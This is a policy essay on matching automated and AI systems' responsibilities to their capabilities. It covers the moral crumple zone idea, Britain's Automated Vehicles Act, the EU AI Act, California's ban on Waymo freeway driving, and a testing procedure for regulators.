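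*Deep Ignorance* describes a limit that reduces risk because the harm depends on the missing ability. Making a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, and filtering a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. The limit stops working once an unrestricted search tool supplies the knowledge, because the model can still read and explain what it finds.

Ford stopped its cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles at high speed, but it didn't reduce what the system was used for, since hands-free mode stayed available. If Ford had also ended hands-free driving at that speed, the limit on braking might have been a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, because the driver would have had a clear reason to watch for stopped cars.

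Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights reduced what its cars handled on their own by sending doubtful crossings to a person, but this fallback failed when a blackout left hundreds of cars needing help at once. A company should therefore judge a fallback by the worst conditions it will have to handle.

Removing a feature from clinical software can be unsafe if users don't know it is gone. If a company removes an urgent warning to avoid the rules for medical devices, a doctor who used the earlier version may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. The change is hard to notice because the earlier version showed no alert on most days either.

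If a company withholds a powerful hacking model, attackers can turn to open-weight models and strip them of their safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tests. AISI later found narrower gaps, but warned that those results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Withholding a model therefore probably delays attackers by months rather than years. The delay is useful if defenders get access to the model first and use the time to find and fix flaws that an open-weight model will later be able to exploit.

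## How regulators can match responsibility to capability

A developer that limits an AI system's capability also decides whether to reduce its responsibilities, and other people often bear the harm if the developer gets this wrong. Regulators can require a system's responsibilities to match its capability. This follows a principle from human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, that each person's or machine's ability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another.

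Control here means actually influencing events, by perceiving a situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but neither guarantees that anyone is exercising it. A driver looking at a phone is able and allowed to brake but is not controlling the car. Ability also includes resources such as time, tools and information. A skilled operator with half a second to react has almost no ability to help. This gives the rule of thumb from human–machine design:

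responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

### When they do not match

A system can have more authority than ability, as Patriot did in automatic mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

People can be held responsible for more than they have the authority or the ability to control. A nurse who must answer for a triage program's decisions but may not overrule them lacks the authority. The shuttle attendant in Las Vegas was allowed to drive but couldn't, because the controller was in a closed storage space. Telling either of them to be more careful would achieve little.

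Giving an AI system more ability than authority is usually safer than the reverse, but it can allow preventable harm, as when Waymo's cars waited for permission at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout. It can also create responsibility that nobody assigned, because people tend to blame whoever could have helped but didn't.

A designer also has to decide who may change how control is divided between the system and a person. A car that can hand the driving to a person at any moment can make that person responsible before they are ready to drive.

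### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system can still take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in its filters and its designers had left out a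 direct water-level indicator.

The Tempe crash fits the idea less well. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The criminal case left out Uber's part in causing the crash. But the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have prevented it, so she did have some control.

A regulator could test for a moral crumple zone before an accident. It could put trained operators in a simulator, give them the warnings and information the real system provides, and count how many prevent the harm. If 19 out of 20 succeed, it is reasonable to rely on the operator, as long as the test also reproduces the boredom of an ordinary shift. If only 6 succeed, the developer has assigned a job that most competent people cannot do and should answer for the failures itself.

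### Four legal tools

Regulators have several ways to connect a system's job to its ability. The table shows where four of them stood in early December 2026.

| Tool | Example | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on conditions of use | California's permits for driverless cars | Where and when the system works | In force |
| A minimum standard | Britain's self-driving test | Ability to do a stated job | Law passed in 2024; full framework expected by late 2027 |
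| A computation threshold | The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models | How much computation went into training | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Duties by use | The EU AI Act's high-risk rules | The job | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Regulators can make a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in, a legal limit on its use. In November 2025, for example, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded the area where Waymo could operate, which had mainly covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Such a limit can narrow a system's task without making it worse at what remains. It works only if the system, or someone supervising it, can recognise the boundary. A city limit is easy to map, but a rule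 against entering roadworks is little use if the car cannot recognise them.

California also requires manufacturers to test autonomous vehicles before deploying them. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

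Those 50,000 miles are too few to show much about how often a car crashes. Waymo puts the human rate in its cities at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 83 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car twice as dangerous would still have a 69 per cent chance. A manufacturer would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The mileage requirement is useful mainly for exposing more frequent problems, such as getting stuck or needing the safety driver to take over. The same rules also include other safety criteria and standards for remote staff, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication.

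### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a minimum capability for self-driving vehicles. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature that its makers intend to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it to intervene immediately. The government must assess a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for towns.

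"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the government must define in a statement of safety principles. The principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim requires comparing the vehicles with what they replace. A robotaxi could drive better than a careful person and still fail to make the roads safer if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

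The Act sets a standard of performance, whereas Article 2(2)(c) of the cluster munitions treaty mainly lists design features. A performance standard gives manufacturers more freedom in how they build a car but makes the regulator's judgement harder. The draft principles show how to turn a job into a list of abilities. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) describes five themes: controlling the vehicle, spotting hazards and reacting to them in time, following traffic law, dealing with other people on the road, and coping with different road conditions.

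The Act also divides responsibility among the people and companies involved:

- An "authorised self-driving entity" answers for whether the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do this.
- A licensed operator handles problems during journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. The government still has to set up the licensing scheme.
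- A "user-in-charge" sits where they could take control but does not have to watch the road while the feature is driving.

Under section 47, the UK Parliament protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions. If the car needs this person to take over, it must give a warning they can perceive, even if they have a disability, and enough time to prepare. It must drive safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if they never respond. Ford's hands-free system would not have met these requirements in the San Antonio crash, because it neither warned the driver nor responded to the stopped car.

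But Ford's system would not have had to meet them, because a car whose driver must watch the road is not travelling autonomously under the Act. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the driver remains responsible at all times when using driver assistance. The Act therefore largely removes the moral crumple zone from authorised self-driving cars but leaves it in place for partial automation. A manufacturer might even keep a very capable system in the driver-assistance category so that the driver remains responsible for its mistakes.

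Most of this is not yet in force. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Consultation on the draft ended in September 2026, and the government plans to present the final version to Parliament in 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). According to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the full framework is due in late 2027, and the principles will also guide yearly evaluations of each fleet. Passenger services have a separate permit scheme, and Lightwood announced regulations for it in April (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

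### The EU's two approaches

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A common approximation is:

training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above it.

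The computation used to train a model is a reasonable first indicator of its ability, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But it doesn't indicate what job the model will do, and a smaller model may sort emergency calls while a larger one writes birthday cards. The figure also stays the same if a developer later removes some of the model's knowledge or cuts off its tools, so regulators can't use it to tell whether a capped model is still good enough for its work. The European Commission can also designate models below the computation threshold, but it bases that decision on their capabilities and reach, not their performance in a particular job.

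The Act's high-risk rules depend on what the AI is used for. They cover listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is close to the human-factors principle, and it would count against a hospital that held a nurse responsible for a program she could not overrule.

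The rules have gaps as a general system of capability floors. They set no minimum accuracy figure, exclude military systems, leave cars mostly to vehicle-approval law, and do not list ordinary email agents. They also depend heavily on the provider's stated purpose, so a chatbot that people use for triage against the provider's advice may fall outside them.

The EU originally planned to apply the rules to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

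### California takes Waymo off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two recent incidents behind the decision. One Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they attempted to block traffic on Interstate 280, and three others entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction zone incident to 5 November.

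In May, Waymo had already paused freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that none of the incidents caused a collision or injury.

Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The cars kept their abilities and continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV therefore restricted the cars in the conditions where they had failed, and made their return depend on the ability they lacked.

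A ban covering only freeway construction zones would have been narrower, but Waymo would have had trouble complying with it. Its cars had entered closed lanes, so it could not rely on them to recognise and avoid every closure. A narrower ban might work if the road authority supplied a feed of closures, kept it up to date and included emergencies. California's new rules already allow for something similar by requiring driverless cars to leave or avoid a designated zone during an incident.

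Waymo also paused freeway service outside California. It had offered this service in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though Potter counts 15 areas. Waymo later recalled its robotaxis over the closed-lane incidents, as *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported on 21 November.

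### Waymo's record and the lost trips

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human rate of 3.77. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

The independent IIHS study supports the general finding. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes were serious enough to count.

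Neither result shows whether the freeway ban was right. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show whether the cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone.

In July 2026, before the ban, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, but it is less useful when cars repeat a particular failure after the company has tried to fix it. A good average can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions, and workers in a closed lane bear that risk without benefiting from the ride.

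The ban's effect on safety also depends on what passengers do instead. Suppose a passenger who stays with Waymo travels 12 miles on ordinary streets instead of 10 on the freeway. At Waymo's reported rate, a million such trips would involve about 8 injury crashes. If human drivers have 1.5 injury crashes per million freeway miles, an invented figure, a million of the 10-mile freeway trips with them would involve 15. If half the passengers stay with Waymo and half switch to human drivers, the replacement trips would average about 11.5 injury crashes per million. The ban would then prevent injury crashes only if Waymo's cars would have had more than about 1.15 per million freeway miles.

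If some passengers stay at home, the ban looks better on safety, but those passengers lose the trip. The DMV could estimate the real figures by asking Waymo how many freeway riders accepted a slower route and by surveying those who did not. Acting before it had these figures was still reasonable, because a car that drives into a work crew could kill several people, and the DMV can lift the restriction later.

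### A procedure for regulators

A regulator can follow the same steps for any system with a safety-critical job.

1. State the job and who answers for it. The description should cover what people actually rely on the system to do, even if its maker's terms of use say otherwise.
2. Derive the abilities that the job needs. These include recognising when a case is beyond the system.
3. Test those abilities in rare conditions as well as ordinary ones, after applying every cap that the developer plans to use.
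4. Test the fallback when many units fail together.
5. Compare the system with what would happen without it, including what users would do if it refused to help.
6. Widen or narrow the job on evidence, using criteria set in advance.

Ordinary use is a slow way to carry out the third step. If one freeway mile in a thousand has a closure, a million miles of driving covers only a thousand miles of closures. Staging closures is quicker. If a car handles 300 varied closures without a mistake, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such closures is below 1 per cent.

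Whether that is good enough depends on how many closures the fleet meets. A fleet that meets 1,000 a week could still make up to 10 mistakes a week. To be confident of fewer than one mistake a year, the company would need about 156,000 staged closures without a mistake, which is impractical. It could instead combine staged tests with simulation and an independent safeguard. If the car misses one closure in 100 and a feed from the road authority misses one in 20, both miss only one in 2,000, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. That still leaves about one incursion every two weeks, so the regulator might allow only a small fleet at first.

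The table applies the steps to one system from each field.

| Step | Robotaxi on freeways | Air-defence battery | Public health chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, and who answers | Carry passengers without a driver; the operating company | Stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft; the military command | Advise how urgently someone needs care; the developer | Clear old mail and flag urgent messages; the supplier for faults, the owner for what they approve |
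| Abilities needed | Recognise closures and police at full speed | Tell aircraft from missiles without an IFF reply | Spot emergencies in partial descriptions and ask about what is missing | Keep instructions through a long session; recognise urgency |
| Rare conditions | Roadworks at night; police slowing traffic | Broken IFF; radar interference | Misleading normal test results; a friend who plays down the symptoms | An inbox large enough to trigger compaction |
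| Many failures together | Hundreds of cars ask for help at once | Several batteries misread the same aircraft | An update makes advice worse for every user | A faulty update reaches every owner |
| What happens otherwise | Human drivers, or slower routes | Crews decide with less time, or missiles get through | Internet searches, a nurse's phone line, or waiting | The owner sorts the mail, or nobody does |
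| Job to allow first | Ordinary streets only, until the cars pass closure tests | Automatic fire against ballistic missiles only | Urging people to get care, with tight limits on reassurance | Suggesting deletions, with separate alerts for urgent mail |

The "first job" in each column is a judgement that test results could change. The battery's first job would be too broad if interference often made its radar show ballistic missiles that weren't there, as happened before the F/A-18 shootdown. A civilian regulator would have no authority over the battery. But states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful, and a defence ministry could add these steps to its review.

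Software updates need particular care because they can change the capability of every copy of a system at once. A developer that replaces a chatbot's model with a smaller one should repeat the relevant tests first. It could then release the change to a few users and watch for missed emergencies before releasing it to everyone.

Britain's Act allows the government to suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected failure. The government must also reduce the chance that people unknowingly keep using a feature that has lost its authorisation. Good evidence depends on companies reporting how much they use their systems. According to IIHS, American driverless-car companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo reports mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

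### Objections

Developers can tune a system to pass a known test. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test cases secret, changing them often and comparing the results with performance in use. Britain's Act also lets the government require a company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. A test that developers can partly game is still better than relying on their assurances, as long as a pass is not permanent.

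Capability floors can also favour large companies, since a company like Waymo can afford far more testing than a new competitor. They can delay useful systems too, which can itself reduce safety. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of average drivers, so postponing 100 million such miles would lead to about 310 more injury crashes. That estimate depends on the accuracy of Waymo's comparison, and a new company's cars may be much worse than Waymo's.

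Regulators have good reason to keep early jobs small and make the tests fit them. A new self-driving company could begin with slow shuttles on one route, which need fewer abilities than freeway taxis, and then earn wider permission. Regulators could also share test tracks and recorded scenarios so that each company does not have to build its own. They should check that companies do not avoid a minimum capability requirement by removing a function that users still expect, as the US rules on clinical software may encourage.

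General-purpose models are harder to fit into the procedure because they have no single use. Often the regulator can instead assess the company that chooses a specific use, such as a hospital supplier that turns a language model into a triage system and can test it for that purpose. The EU AI Act takes this approach. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one is treated as the provider and has the provider's duties.

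Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain is using it directly, with no supplier in between. The developer can see that many people use it this way, so the regulator should treat common, foreseeable uses as jobs and require tests for the dangerous ones. It cannot do this for every use. Thresholds and direct tests of capability are better suited to harms that depend on ability alone, such as help with biological weapons, because the job matters much less there.

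Some people would rather rely on liability law, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. Companies know their systems better than regulators do, and liability gives them a reason to fix faults that no test anticipated. Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a company with £50 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing £1 billion of harm. The expected harm is £10 million, but the company expects to pay only £500,000, so it has too little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap if insurers can estimate the risk.

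Liability is also weak against errors of omission. A patient whose chatbot failed to mention an emergency may never learn that it should have, and the family would have to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome. Published test results would help the family by showing what the system could do and what its developer knew about its limits.
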